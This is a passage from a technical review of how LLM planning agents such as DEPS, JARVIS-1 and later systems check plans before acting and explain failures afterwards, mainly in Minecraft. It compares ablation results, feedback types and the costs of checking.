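*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* gives an example of a wrong diagnosis that led to many wasted attempts. In a text game, the agent had picked up a recipe that called for mixing ingredients. It then tried to use a blank sheet of paper, but the game didn't recognise the command. The agent concluded that it had the wrong name or method for the paper, and made 39 attempts combining two verbs with two spellings of the name, without ever trying "mix". It already had evidence against this diagnosis, because it had picked up the recipe using a shortened name.

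The explanation prompt in JARVIS-1 encourages a different fixed idea. All three examples follow one pattern, in which the step needs an item, the inventory doesn't have it, and the agent should get it. None of them shows a step that failed although the agent had everything it needed. Suppose the agent has come back without iron ore:

| Why there is no iron ore | What the agent holds | Useful repair | Information that would reveal the cause |
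| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It has no suitable pickaxe | no stone pickaxe | craft one | inventory |
| There is no ore nearby | stone pickaxe | search elsewhere or deeper | position, visible blocks |
| Something blocks the way | stone pickaxe | clear the block | position over time |
| The controller ran out of time | stone pickaxe | try again | progress at the time limit |

A model given only the failed line and the inventory can't tell the last three rows apart. The prompt gives it one kind of answer to copy, which is wrong for all three.

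These cases are probably common. Suppose the planner forgets the stone pickaxe in one plan out of ten, and the controller gets the ore 40% of the time with the pickaxe and never without it. Out of 100 attempts, 10 fail because the agent has no pickaxe, and 54 fail even though it has one. An explainer that attributed every failure to a missing item would be wrong about five times out of six.

A simple program could catch most of these errors by comparing the tool and materials in the failed line with the inventory. If the inventory has everything, the planner should not change the recipes. The program would still give the wrong answer if the line listed the wrong tool, such as a wooden pickaxe for iron ore.

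The DEPS diamond log contains a real example of a wrong explanation. The agent failed to craft a furnace. According to the explanation, it had no crafting table, but the inventory in the same prompt listed one. The actual fault was that the plan's line for the furnace didn't specify the table as its tool. The planner correctly added the table to that line instead of crafting another. The explanation had at least directed the planner to the crafting table, but a planner that can recover from a wrong diagnosis may need the diagnosis less than the DEPS design assumes.

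With better feedback, the same method produces other kinds of explanation. DEPS also ran on ALFWorld, where the descriptor reports what is at the agent's location. In that prompt's example, the agent fails to pick up a tomato at the fridge, and the description shows that there is no tomato there. The explanation is that the tomato is probably somewhere else, most likely on the dining table, so the new plan sends the agent to look there. A Minecraft agent that can't find iron ore needs the same kind of diagnosis, but the inventory prompt doesn't contain the information to reach it.

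A model can become more likely to repeat an action after being correctly told that it failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measures how likely small language models are to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. Among four candidate actions, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When the models wrote out their most likely next action, it was an exact copy of the failed call in 19% of cases, compared with none before. The paper attributes this to the models' tendency to copy the failed call from the prompt, which outweighs the message that the call didn't work.

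DEPS keeps every failed plan in its prompt, so it is exposed to this effect. The final sentence of each explanation, such as "So I need to craft planks first", may help by giving the model a different action to copy. The study tested only small models, and larger ones are probably less prone to repetition. It recommends changing the context after a failure without repeating the failed action. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) instead trains a small model, Qwen3-8B, to reflect on its failures without being prompted.

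### Giving the explainer more to work with

In *DecompGym*, reflection helped most when the feedback identified the defect. For most of GPT-6 Luna's failures, the feedback showed only that the result missed the target, and reflection did not help. The model solved 75 of 81 problems within three attempts with reflection and 76 without it.

Xie and colleagues tested the same idea in Minecraft. After each sub-goal, a monitoring program fills in a fixed record:

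- the sub-goal and whether it succeeded
- what changed in the agent's state and in its inventory
- the type of failure, from a list of 11, such as "stuck while moving" or "target unreachable"
- how much progress the agent made, and whether it has stalled

The system counts the agent as stalled if, over a recent window of time, the variance of its position is below one threshold and the total change in its inventory is at or below another. This test detects an agent pushing against a wall, but it would miss one running in large circles and could mistake waiting at a furnace for being stuck. The system therefore changes its detection method according to the kind of sub-goal.

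When failures repeat, a language model uses the records to write a remedy, which must include the situation it applies to, the pattern of failure and a repair the agent can carry out. The prompt forbids general advice such as "try again". A later version of the system, renamed *MineEvolve*, adds a step that rejects remedies that are vague, impossible to carry out or in conflict with better-supported ones. The planner then keeps the part of the plan that still works and rewrites the rest.

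In one of the paper's cases, the agent keeps walking towards a tree and gets no wood. Its empty inventory doesn't explain the failure, because mining logs takes no tool. The record shows that the agent has barely moved and has gained no items, and that the failure type is "stuck". The remedy is to clear the block in the way or take another route, and the new plan starts by breaking a block of dirt.

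An agent can complete every sub-goal and still fail the task by running out of time, because the plan left out something useful for a long journey. JARVIS-1 doesn't run self-explain in such a case, because only a failed step triggers it. Steve-Evolving also examines whole tasks that failed in this way and records what the plan should have included.

The most direct test of diagnosis compares three kinds of feedback on 42 hard tasks involving iron, redstone, diamonds and armour, with Qwen3.5-Plus as the planner.

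| Feedback | Success on hard tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Success or failure only | 27.1% |
| The model's own reflection on what happened | 30.0% |
| The structured record | 37.1% |

On these tasks, the planner gained more from better information about the failure than from reflecting on it. Having the model reflect on the run added three points to a bare report of success or failure, while the structured record added ten.

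The difference also grew as the agent gained experience. All the agents started at 25.1% with an empty store of knowledge. After 400 episodes, an agent that stored its reflections as free text reached 29.6%, while one that stored structured remedies and skills, which are summaries of procedures that worked, reached 35.0%. In another test, when Xie and colleagues removed the stored lessons from failures, success on the hard tasks, weighted by the number of tasks in each group, fell from 36.8% to 27.7%. Removing the skills instead lowered it only to 34.0%, so in this system the agent learned more from its failures than from its successes.

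The results for diamonds are harder to interpret because two experiments with different protocols gave different baselines. In one, success on seven diamond tasks rose from 2.9% with no stored knowledge to 17.6% after the agent had practised on a mixture of easier tasks and diamond tasks. In the other, which tested growing experience, an agent with an empty store had a 9.0% success rate on diamonds. The larger gain in the first experiment shouldn't be taken as the general effect of remembering failures.

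*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) describes HExA, an agent that solves two-dimensional physics puzzles by placing a red ball so that it sets other objects in motion. After each batch of puzzles, a language model updates a collection of skills and mistakes. Each mistake entry records the recurring failure, its root cause and a correction separately.

In a puzzle called Catapult, for example, the agent has to fling a green ball into a basket. It repeatedly adjusts the drop height in small steps and gets wildly different results, because it assumes that small changes in height have small effects, which isn't true in some regions. The correction is to switch to bisection, trying the midpoint between two placements that send the ball to either side of the target.

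On one puzzle the agent had not seen before, the target was at 3.50. A drop from a height of −0.5 sent the green ball to 4.78, and a drop from 0.0 sent it to −0.92, behind the catapult. The agent inferred that it was in one of the erratic regions and tried −0.25. The ball landed at 3.29, which was close enough to solve the puzzle. An inventory-style explanation of the second drop might have been that the ball fell short and needed slightly more or less height. The record includes a warning against this habit.

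Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved none of the Catapult puzzles without experimenting. It solved 11% when it could experiment but carried nothing over from one puzzle to the next, and 82.7% with HExA's collection. On another hard puzzle type, Pass the Parcel, the figures were 0%, 20% and 96%. With GPT-6 Astra, HExA solved 100% of one type and 76% of the other, compared with 6% and 0% for the model alone. Agents that stored whole past episodes did better than those with no memory but worse than HExA. On Catapult they reached 62.9% and 49%, while adding two to four times as much text to the prompt. Chandra and colleagues also compare HExA with Reflexion, which they class as a method without lasting memory, presumably because its lessons are used only in further attempts at the same task.

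These gains come from the skills and the mistakes together, so they don't show how much the diagnoses contributed. The most relevant test for self-explain varied how much feedback the agent received once it had the collection. With no feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19% of the puzzles, or 45% when it could reason at length. When told only whether an attempt had succeeded, it solved 90%. With all of the simulation tools, it solved 91%.

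This seems to contradict the Minecraft results, where a bare report of success or failure was the weakest feedback. The difference is probably due to what the agents already knew and how quickly they could try again. HExA had learned how a catapult behaves and could test another placement immediately. In Minecraft, a failure could result from a missing tool, a blocked path or an empty cave, and each new guess takes minutes of play.

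*Reflect After Failure* (2026) describes an agent for spatial reasoning tasks that also ties each lesson to its evidence. The agent's planner writes small programs, and after failures a language model compares several programs written for the same problem. Every lesson it stores must include the kind of failure, when the lesson applies, what to do, what to avoid and which programs support it. The model is instructed to write lessons on how to use the available operations better and not to give answers that fit only one problem.

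To avoid reading too much into a single failure, it also lets the model record a systematic failure only if at least two programs failed and gave the same answer. The explainers in DEPS and JARVIS-1 have no such rule, so a single timeout is enough for them to change the plan. A similar rule in a Minecraft agent could require two failed searches with the right pickaxe before the planner concludes that the area has no iron.

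## Using self-check and self-explain in one loop

JARVIS-1 runs self-check before the agent moves and self-explain after a step fails. Written as one procedure, the loop looks like this, with letters at the points where the paper leaves a question open:

```
plan = WRITE_PLAN(task, inventory, surroundings)
plan = CHECK_AND_REVISE(plan, inventory)

while the task is unfinished and game time remains:
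    step   = next sub-goal in plan
    result = controller carries out step                  # (a) for how long?
    if result is a failure:
        cause = EXPLAIN(step, current inventory)
        plan  = WRITE_PLAN(task, current inventory, cause)   # (b) how many times?
        plan  = CHECK_AND_REVISE(plan, current inventory)    # (c) at all?

CHECK_AND_REVISE(plan, inventory):
    repeat up to N times:                                 # (d) what is N?
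        fault = CHECK(plan, inventory)
        if there is no fault: return plan
        plan = REVISE(plan, fault)
    return plan                                           # (e) unchecked
```

Wang and colleagues describe the first pass clearly but are vaguer about what follows a failure. They write that the agent interleaves the two mechanisms, which suggests that a plan written after a failure is also checked, but they never say so explicitly. They report that JARVIS-1 usually needed two or three replanning rounds, though this is not a limit.

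If *N* is 1, the planner fixes the fault it found and the agent starts with a revised plan that nothing has tested. One fix is sometimes not enough, as when the wooden axe plan ran short of planks after the planner added a table. Without a limit, the agent never starts if the model keeps finding faults.

Later systems settle some of these questions. *PreFlect* (2026) describes an agent that checks every plan it generates, including those it writes after a failure. The checker is a separate agent running on the same language model. It diagnoses the plan in one conversation turn and, if it finds a critical error, revises the plan in a second. It also receives a summary of what the agent has done so far, which the JARVIS-1 check prompt leaves out. The revised plan apparently goes straight to execution, so *N* is 1.

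*Goal2Skill* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets limits for a robot that handles objects. Each attempt at a sub-task may take up to 320 steps, each sub-task gets at most three attempts, and the whole task may take up to 1,300 steps. If the robot finishes its plan without meeting the goal, it may replan up to three more times.

### A diamond and a broken pickaxe

Suppose an agent with an empty inventory has to get a diamond, and the first draft of its plan calls for 8 cobblestone. The table lists the materials at each of two checks. By the second check, the planner has raised the cobblestone from 8 to 11. The table leaves out tools, which stay in the inventory.

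| Step | First check | Second check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mine 4 logs | 4 logs | 4 logs |
| Craft 16 planks | 16 planks | 16 planks |
| Craft a crafting table | 12 planks | 12 planks |
| Craft 8 sticks | 8 planks, 8 sticks | 8 planks, 8 sticks |
| Craft a wooden pickaxe | 5 planks, 6 sticks | 5 planks, 6 sticks |
| Mine cobblestone | the same, plus 8 cobblestone | the same, plus 11 cobblestone |
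| Craft a stone pickaxe | 5 planks, 4 sticks, 5 cobblestone | 5 planks, 4 sticks, 8 cobblestone |
| Craft a furnace | fails: 3 cobblestone short | 5 planks, 4 sticks |
| Mine 3 iron ore | | the same, plus 3 iron ore |
| Smelt 3 iron ingots, burning 2 planks | | 3 planks, 4 sticks, 3 ingots |
| Craft an iron pickaxe | | 3 planks, 2 sticks |
| Mine 1 diamond | | the same, plus 1 diamond |

The check caught the flaw, but missing it would have done little harm. The agent would have failed to craft a furnace while standing next to the stone it had just dug, and it could have fixed this by digging three more blocks.

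The agent now carries out the first eleven steps and starts looking for a diamond. After 250 blocks the iron pickaxe breaks, and the step fails. No check of the plan could have predicted this. The failure is easy for the explainer to diagnose because the failed line lists an iron pickaxe, the inventory no longer has one, and all three worked examples in its prompt have this form.

The planner writes a new plan using what the agent has: 3 planks, 2 sticks, the table, the furnace, two older pickaxes and a lot of stone. The agent will mine three iron ore with the stone pickaxe, smelt them, craft another iron pickaxe and continue digging. The plan passes the check, but it uses almost all the planks and sticks, since smelting burns two of the three planks and the pickaxe takes both sticks.

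If the second iron pickaxe also breaks, the agent has one plank and no sticks. The answer to question (c) matters here, because a check would show at once that the agent needs wood for sticks and, unless it has found coal, for fuel. Without the check, the agent would probably mine three more iron ore first, smelt one and then discover that it can't continue.

One more log at the start would have supplied the wood for that third pickaxe, with two planks for the sticks and two as fuel to smelt the iron. Neither self-check nor self-explain is likely to add that log to the plan, because the original plan contained no error for self-check to find, and self-explain starts only after a step has failed.

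### Which failures each mechanism can catch

| What goes wrong | Self-check, before acting | Self-explain, after the step fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plan lacks a tool or enough materials | finds it, if the model knows the recipe | finds it |
| A pickaxe breaks | can't foresee it | finds it, because the pickaxe is gone from the inventory |
| There are no sheep nearby | can't foresee it | needs more feedback than the inventory |
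| The model has a recipe wrong | passes the plan | learns that the step failed, but may keep the wrong recipe |
| The controller fails at a sound step | passes the plan, but treats the step as certain to succeed | tends to blame the plan |

The failure in the first row is the only one that can be either prevented or repaired. Only self-explain handles the next two, and the last two cause trouble for both mechanisms.

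Acting on a wrong recipe exposes the error, but the model often fails to correct it. Lee and colleagues asked a small model to correct its recipes after failures and measured how much they improved. In their text-only Minecraft, it reached 57%, barely better than the 53% of an otherwise identical agent that never revised its recipes. In two versions of the game with imperfect controllers, both agents levelled off at about 40%.

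Their own method replaces the explanation with counting. For each item, a program records how often each of three actions, mining, crafting and smelting, has succeeded and failed. It rules out an action when

*F* ≥ *S* + 2

where *F* is the number of failures and *S* the number of successes. The margin of two allows for some controller errors. Once the program has ruled out all three actions, it concludes that the recipe must be wrong, builds a new one from the recipes of similar items the agent has already obtained, and clears the counts. When the agent does obtain the item, the program stores what the game actually consumed.

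For an item the agent has never obtained, the program changes the recipe only after six failures. That is slow, but a single timeout no longer causes a rewrite. The margin is still small for a weak controller. A controller that gets iron ore in 40% of its attempts, like the one in DEPS, fails twice in a row 36% of the time, and the program would then rule out mining, which is the correct action. Lee and colleagues found that the best margin depends on the controller, since a larger margin wastes time on actions that can never work.

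*REMAC* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule to separate planning errors from controller errors. Its simulated kitchen robots use a model that reads images as well as text. Before each sub-task, the model looks at the scene and judges whether the preconditions hold. If they don't, it treats the plan as faulty, states the reason and replans. After the sub-task, it judges whether the robot achieved the intended result. If not, it treats the controller as faulty. The robot then checks the preconditions again, because the failed attempt may have moved things, and retries with the same plan.

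In Minecraft, this rule would correct the JARVIS-1 explainer's most common mistake. An agent that holds a stone pickaxe and has found no iron ore would keep looking, and the planner would not change its recipes. But the rule depends on the first judgement being right. If the model treats a wooden pickaxe as able to mine iron, the precondition check passes, the model attributes the failure to the controller, and the agent repeats a step that cannot succeed.

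To guard against this, Liu and colleagues' robot normally responds to a failure by retrying the sub-task, then adjusting its instructions, and rewrites the rest of the plan only if those corrections fail. If the evidence already points to a fault in the plan, it can go straight to rewriting. The system also checks the overall goal at the end to catch false reports of success. In one run, the robot had to uncover two hidden cubes, and its records listed both as uncovered although one container was still closed. The robot failed the final check, the model found the wrong entry, and the robot repeated that step.

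When the researchers removed the diagnosis, the robot could still detect failures but could only repeat the same sub-task. Average success on two tasks fell from 28.0% to 17.5%.

The REMAC results come from four kitchen tasks with ten trials each. A robot without checks completed 2 of the 40 trials, and a robot with both checks completed 13. A third version, which also carried its reflections into a new attempt, completed 18. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't test the two checks separately.

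Checking only the next step slowed even the successful runs. In the microwave task, the robot picked up the vegetable, walked to the microwave and only then found that it couldn't open the door with its gripper full. It had to put the vegetable down, open the door and pick the vegetable up again. Successful runs took 14.0 seconds on average, compared with 8.3 seconds once the robot had learned to open the door first. A self-check that simulates the whole plan could find this fault before the robot moves.

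### Whether the two halves need each other

Two studies removed self-check and self-explain one at a time. *MIRROR* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that answers requests by calling online tools. One agent splits the request into sub-tasks, a second chooses the tools and their settings, and a third writes the answer. Each agent scores its own output and revises it if the score is below a threshold. After the tools have run, the system stores what went wrong and uses it in the next attempt. The tests used GPT-4o mini on StableToolBench, a benchmark of tool-use requests, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

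*Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having the agent update its own models while it works. Before each step, one model proposes several actions, a second scores each from 0 to 100, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. Afterwards, a third model assesses what happened. At milestones, such as leaving a room, it also reassesses earlier actions, since one that looked successful may have blocked a later one, for example by putting an object in the only compartment big enough for another. The agent then trains the proposing and scoring models on these assessments.

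The table shows success rates when either self-check or self-explain is removed from the loop. The household tasks take place in simulated homes. In the cupboard test, a robot arm has to fit objects into compartments, so the success rate is the share of objects placed.

| Test | Neither | Only before acting | Only after acting | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool use (Guo and colleagues) | 77.8% | 80.5% | 78.7% | 85.7% |
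| Household tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 10.4% | 12.5% | 11.5% | 33.7% |
| Cupboard (Hong and colleagues) | 44.5% | 45.2% | 53.5% | 60.2% |

In every row, the two halves together produce a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. For tool use, the separate gains are 2.7 and 0.9 points, and the joint gain is 7.9.

Part of the tool-use result follows from how the system works. It starts a new attempt when execution fails or when the third agent gives its own answer a low score, so removing the scores also disables much of the second mechanism. The third agent's score comes after all the tools have run, whereas self-check happens before acting. The closest equivalent to self-check is the first agent's score for its own plan, and removing only that score lowered performance by 3.6 points.

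The same system did little to help the model meet every constraint on TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark. With GPT-4o, it produced a plan for every task, compared with 86% of tasks for a baseline that alternates between reasoning and acting. But the share of plans that met every constraint was 2.2% for both.

On the household tasks, using only one half of the loop was sometimes worse than using neither. The agent that learned from outcomes but didn't compare actions beforehand succeeded in 3.2% of the hybrid tasks, which mix several kinds of difficulty, while the agent with neither half succeeded in 12.9%. Judging by the percentages, there were 31 of these tasks, so the difference is one success against four. The same pattern appears in two of the other three categories, though, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Hong and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses its actions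 badly also gets poor material to learn from, while an agent that only scores actions beforehand never finds out that its scores are wrong.

JARVIS-1 has this second problem. When a step fails, the explanation goes to the planner but not into the check prompt. If the game has just shown that an iron nugget can't be mined, the planner may correct its plan, but the next check still starts from the model's earlier assumption that it can. Adding recent explanations to the check prompt would be an easy fix, though neither study tests it in that form.

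### When a check pays

A check is worth running when the failures it prevents cost more than the check itself and the damage from its false alarms. Let *q* be the probability that a plan is flawed and *d* the probability that the check catches the flaw. *L* is the extra cost of discovering the flaw in the game instead of fixing it in advance. The check costs *c*, it rejects a sound plan with probability *a*, and each needless revision costs *R*. Assuming that the planner repairs every flaw the check catches, the check pays when

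*q* · *d* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *q*) · *a* · *R*

The next table uses illustrative numbers, which assume that each call to the model takes 10 seconds and that one needless revision in ten breaks a sound plan. In the first case, the agent is about to dig for diamonds, and a flaw in its plan would force it to climb out, find wood and dig down again, which takes about ten minutes. In the second, the agent gathers logs and crafts a few wooden items next to the tree. If that plan has a flaw, a crafting action fails at once, and the agent needs one call to explain the failure and another to replan, which is one call more than fixing the plan beforehand.

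| | Deep mining | Gathering wood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan is flawed (*q*) | 30% | 5% |
| Check catches the flaw (*d*) | 60% | 60% |
| Extra cost of the failure (*L*) | 600 s | 10 s |
| Check rejects a sound plan (*a*) | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of a needless revision (*R*) | 10 + 0.1 × 600 = 70 s | 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 11 s |
| Expected saving, *q* · *d* · *L* | 108 s | 0.3 s |
| Expected cost, *c* + (1 − *q*) · *a* · *R* | 15 s | 11 s |

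For deep mining, the check saves about a minute and a half per plan, and it would still break even if only one plan in twenty were flawed. For gathering wood, the check would lose time even if every plan were flawed, because it takes 10 seconds and catching 60% of the flaws saves at most 6 seconds per plan.

The deep-mining result is fairly robust but not certain. If the check rejected half of all sound plans and half of those needless revisions broke the plans, the expected time would rise to about 119 seconds, and the check would no longer save time. The value of *d* may also be lower than 60%, since a plan can fail for reasons that no inventory check can find.

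The answer also depends on what the developer measures. If only game time matters and the game waits for the model, *c* drops out, and false alarms are the check's only drawback. A check can therefore raise a benchmark score slightly without being worth the tokens it uses.

More reflection does not always help. In the tool-use tests, the system scored 83.4% with up to three rounds of reflection after acting, 85.7% with five and 82.3% with seven. Tokens per request rose from 12,800 to 13,600 and then to 17,200. Guo and colleagues suggest that the extra rounds added redundant text and new reasoning errors. Raising the passing score for plans from 7 to 9 did help, increasing the result from 82.3% to 85.7%.

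### Deciding whether to reflect at all

The formula needs an estimate of *q* for the plan in hand, and the planner doesn't come with one. Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*, trained small models to make this kind of decision at every step. Their method, KnowSelf, starts from recorded runs in which the correct next action is known. The untrained model predicts that action, and the result puts the step into one of three groups:

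- If the prediction is right, the model should act at once.
- If it is wrong but the model corrects it after a prompt to think again, the model should reflect.
- If it is still wrong, the model should look up outside knowledge.

The last two groups correspond to slips and false beliefs. The researchers then trained the model to reflect or look up information on its own in situations like those in the second and third groups.

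On ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B trained in this way scored 84.3% while looking up knowledge for 15% of its actions. The best rival method that added knowledge to every action scored 77.6% with the same model. On WebShop, the scores were 67.1% with lookups for 17% of actions and 61.8% with knowledge for all of them. Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, looked up knowledge more often, for 26% of its ALFWorld actions. When given knowledge at every step, it did worse than a version that looked things up selectively and never reflected.

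For both models, a version that could only reflect beat a version that could only look things up, so most of the errors in ALFWorld seem to have been slips rather than gaps in knowledge. Minecraft has hundreds of recipes, so models this small may well lack more of the knowledge they need there. A Minecraft version would also need recorded runs with a known correct action at each step, which are harder to get because the game has so many ways to reach the same goal.

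Qiao and colleagues also tried to get the same behaviour from larger reasoning models through instructions alone. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to put a saltshaker in a drawer. The model was at the open drawer and had chosen the right action, but then it stopped to reflect. It decided that the saltshaker might fall inside, closed the drawer, and then tried to put the saltshaker in.

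## Measured gains in Minecraft

Most of the evidence from Minecraft comes from comparing whole agents. An agent that explains its failures may beat one that doesn't, but the two usually differ in other ways, such as the language model, prompt or memory. An ablation avoids this problem by removing one part and keeping the rest the same. The paper that introduced self-check reports several ablations, but none that removes self-check.

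### DEPS

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested DEPS on 71 tasks, from making a wooden door to obtaining a diamond. The agent started each run at a random place in a new world with only an axe. The time limit was between 3,000 and 12,000 game steps, or two and a half to ten minutes. The researchers ran every task 30 times with each method, using the same controller throughout.

| Method | Language model | Average success |
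| --- | --- | --- |
| One plan at the start | text-davinci-03 | 15.4% |
| ProgPrompt (plan written as a program) | Codex | 16.9% |
| Chain of thought (reasoning before planning) | text-davinci-03 | 18.9% |
| Inner Monologue (feedback after each step) | text-davinci-03 | 21.6% |
| Code as Policies (plan written as a program) | Codex | 25.8% |
| DEPS without its selector | Codex | 39.4% |
| DEPS | Codex | 48.6% |

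The most relevant result for self-explain comes from DEPS without the selector, since the selector plays no part in diagnosing failures. This version beat the best rival, Code as Policies, by 13.6 points with the same language model. With about 2,000 runs per method, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Inner Monologue would be a more informative comparison because it also tells the planner how each step went, which makes it close to DEPS without the explanations. DEPS without the selector beat it by 17.7 points, but Inner Monologue ran on a different language model. Wang and colleagues write that all the methods used the same model, then list two. ProgPrompt ran on Codex, as DEPS did, and still scored below Inner Monologue, so Codex didn't guarantee a good score. Even so, the results can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the explanations.

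Code as Policies uses the right model for this comparison but leaves out more of the loop. Wang and colleagues class it among the methods that assume the first plan is correct, so the 13.6-point difference reflects the combined effect of describing a failure, explaining it and planning again.

The gain was also very uneven. Success on hunting and food tasks, such as cooking beef, rose from 8.7% to 45.7%. For simple tools it rose only from 60.1% to 66.1%, and for iron items from 0.6% to 4.6%. (The paper's task groups add up to 69 tasks, and its averages fit that number better than 71.)

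A second experiment limited how often the full agent could replan. The last column below weights each group's result by its number of tasks.

| Most replanning rounds allowed | Basic items | Hunting and food | Iron items | All tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 28.6% | 15.1% | 0.6% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 50.6% | 20.1% | 2.3% | 27.1% |
| 3 | 68.1% | 40.3% | 2.9% | 35.6% |
| 5 | 79.8% | 40.8% | 2.9% | 41.2% |
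| No limit (7 or 8 in practice) | 79.8% | 62.4% | 12.6% | 48.6% |

The first round produced the largest gain, about 11 points. Results for basic items stopped improving at five rounds, while results for iron items hardly improved until the limit on rounds was removed, then quadrupled. This pattern makes sense if each explanation repairs only the fault that stopped the agent, as described earlier.

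These results are good evidence that replanning helps, but weaker evidence that explaining does, because every extra round also gives the planner an up-to-date inventory and the controller another try. The experiment has no version that replans without an explanation.

### What remains when the controller is perfect

Wang and colleagues also ran DEPS in MC-Textworld, a text-only version of the game that keeps the recipes and mining rules and needs no controller.

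| Task group | Minecraft with a learned controller | Text-only version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic items | 79.8% | 100% |
| Hunting and food | 62.4% | 80.0% |
| Iron items | 12.6% | 69.6% |
| Diamond | 0.6% | 50.0% |

They conclude that the controller causes most of the drop on the hard tasks, and the iron and diamond results support this. If planning and control fail independently, dividing the first column by the second gives a rough estimate of the success rate with perfect planning. Success on iron items would rise from 12.6% to about 18%. Success on the diamond would rise only from 0.6% to about 1.2%, so no check or explanation could have made this agent good at finding diamonds.

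The second column also shows the remaining planning error. Even when nothing could go wrong in the world, DEPS failed on about 30% of iron items and half of its diamond attempts after all its rounds of explanation. These percentages are probably rough, since 69.57% matches 16 out of 23 and the others also look like fractions with small denominators.

### JARVIS-1 and the ablation it lacks

JARVIS-1 followed in November 2023. Wang and colleagues tested it on more than 200 tasks in 11 groups, with at least 30 runs for nearly every task and 728 for obtaining a diamond. They also reran the older methods. The table shows five of the groups.

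| Task group | One plan at the start | Inner Monologue | DEPS | JARVIS-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wood | 27.3% | 60.2% | 80.2% | 88.8% |
| Stone | 20.2% | 52.9% | 69.3% | 88.7% |
| Iron | 3.3% | 5.2% | 16.9% | 34.6% |
| Food | 9.4% | 20.8% | 22.9% | 46.8% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 9.0% |

JARVIS-1 did best in every group, and its relative lead over DEPS was largest on the diamond tasks. It usually reached a workable plan in two or three replanning rounds, while DEPS needed more than six, close to the most its prompt could hold.

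According to a figure caption in the paper, interleaving self-check and self-explain "significantly boosts" the correctness and robustness of the plans. No experiment tests this claim. The ablations vary the language model, the size of the memory and how the agent searches it, but keep both mechanisms in place.

The comparison with DEPS doesn't isolate the effect of self-check, because JARVIS-1 also added a text description of what the agent sees and a memory of past successes, which held 425 runs after four rounds of practice. Wang and colleagues credit the higher success rates to that stored experience. A good self-check would reduce the number of replanning rounds, but so would copying from plans that had already worked in the game.

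In the language-model ablation, JARVIS-1 did almost as well with ChatGPT as with GPT-4 but much worse with Llama 2 70B, which Wang and colleagues attribute to that model's poor knowledge of Minecraft. A much smaller Llama 2 model, fine-tuned on text about the game, performed about as well as ChatGPT. Self-check evidently didn't make up for a planner's missing knowledge of recipes, as one would expect when the same model writes and checks the plan.

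The released code doesn't show how much self-check contributes either. In its README, Wang and colleagues list self-check as removed "for efficient planning", but the release also lacks the component that describes the scene and the image-based memory search, and its memory file is incomplete. Anyone who ran this code and scored below the paper's results couldn't tell which missing part was responsible.

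The README gives no success rates with and without the check. If the team had measured a large gain from self-check, they probably would not have dropped it to save time, though GPT-4 calls in 2023 were slow and expensive enough that they might have. Wang and colleagues published the paper in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2024 with the same abstract, which mentions no test of either mechanism.

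### Easy settings and noisy rates

The researchers tested JARVIS-1 in an easier version of Minecraft. They set the difficulty to peaceful, which removes monsters, and made it permanently day. An agent that died came back with everything it had been carrying. Outside the wood groups, agents started nearly every task with an iron axe.

These settings remove some of the surprises that only self-explain could handle, such as a death that empties the inventory halfway through a plan. They also make inventory predictions more reliable, which favours self-check. JARVIS-1 and competing agents would probably have lower success rates under normal rules.

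Peaceful mode, though easier overall, may have made one task harder. JARVIS-1 crafted a crossbow in only 4.7% of 63 runs, while its success on the other 21 tasks in the iron group ranged from 25% to 55%. A crossbow takes two pieces of string, which players usually get by killing spiders. Peaceful mode has no spiders, so a plan to kill two of them would always fail, even though it would pass any check of the recipe.

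The rates for single tasks are noisy too. In these tests DEPS obtained a diamond in 2.0% of runs and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%, although the pickaxe takes three diamonds. JARVIS-1 made a diamond sword, which takes two diamonds, in 11.3% of 97 runs, but obtained a diamond in 9.2% of 728 runs. The true rates for obtaining a diamond are very unlikely to be lower than those for making the tools, because the tasks had the same time limit.

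Results from longer games give some evidence that replanning after a failure helps. When the researchers extended the time limit for making a diamond pickaxe from 20 to 60 minutes, JARVIS-1's success rate rose from 6.2% to 12.5%. The rate for VPT, a neural network that OpenAI trained on videos of people playing and then fine-tuned for this task, rose only from 2.5% to 3%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agents do when a pickaxe breaks. JARVIS-1 replaces it, while VPT starts mining with the wrong tools or crafting things it doesn't need.

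VPT has no language-model planner, so this compares having a planner with not having one. The fivefold improvement claimed in the abstract also seems to come from dividing JARVIS-1's result after 60 minutes by VPT's after 20. The ratio is about 2.5 when both agents have 20 minutes and about 4 when both have 60.

### The same agents with newer models

The 2023 results came from models that are now several generations old. *MineEvolve* (2026) reruns DEPS and JARVIS-1 on 70 tasks with five much newer planners. Both agents used the STEVE-1 controller in the same worlds, with the same limits on time and model calls. The hard tasks are those involving iron, redstone, diamonds and armour.

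| Planner | DEPS, all tasks | JARVIS-1, all tasks | DEPS, hard tasks | JARVIS-1, hard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 28.9% | 41.8% | 9.7% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 29.3% | 42.6% | 9.7% | 23.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.9% | 40.8% | 8.8% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.7% | 42.0% | 10.1% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 44.0% | 11.9% | 25.1% |

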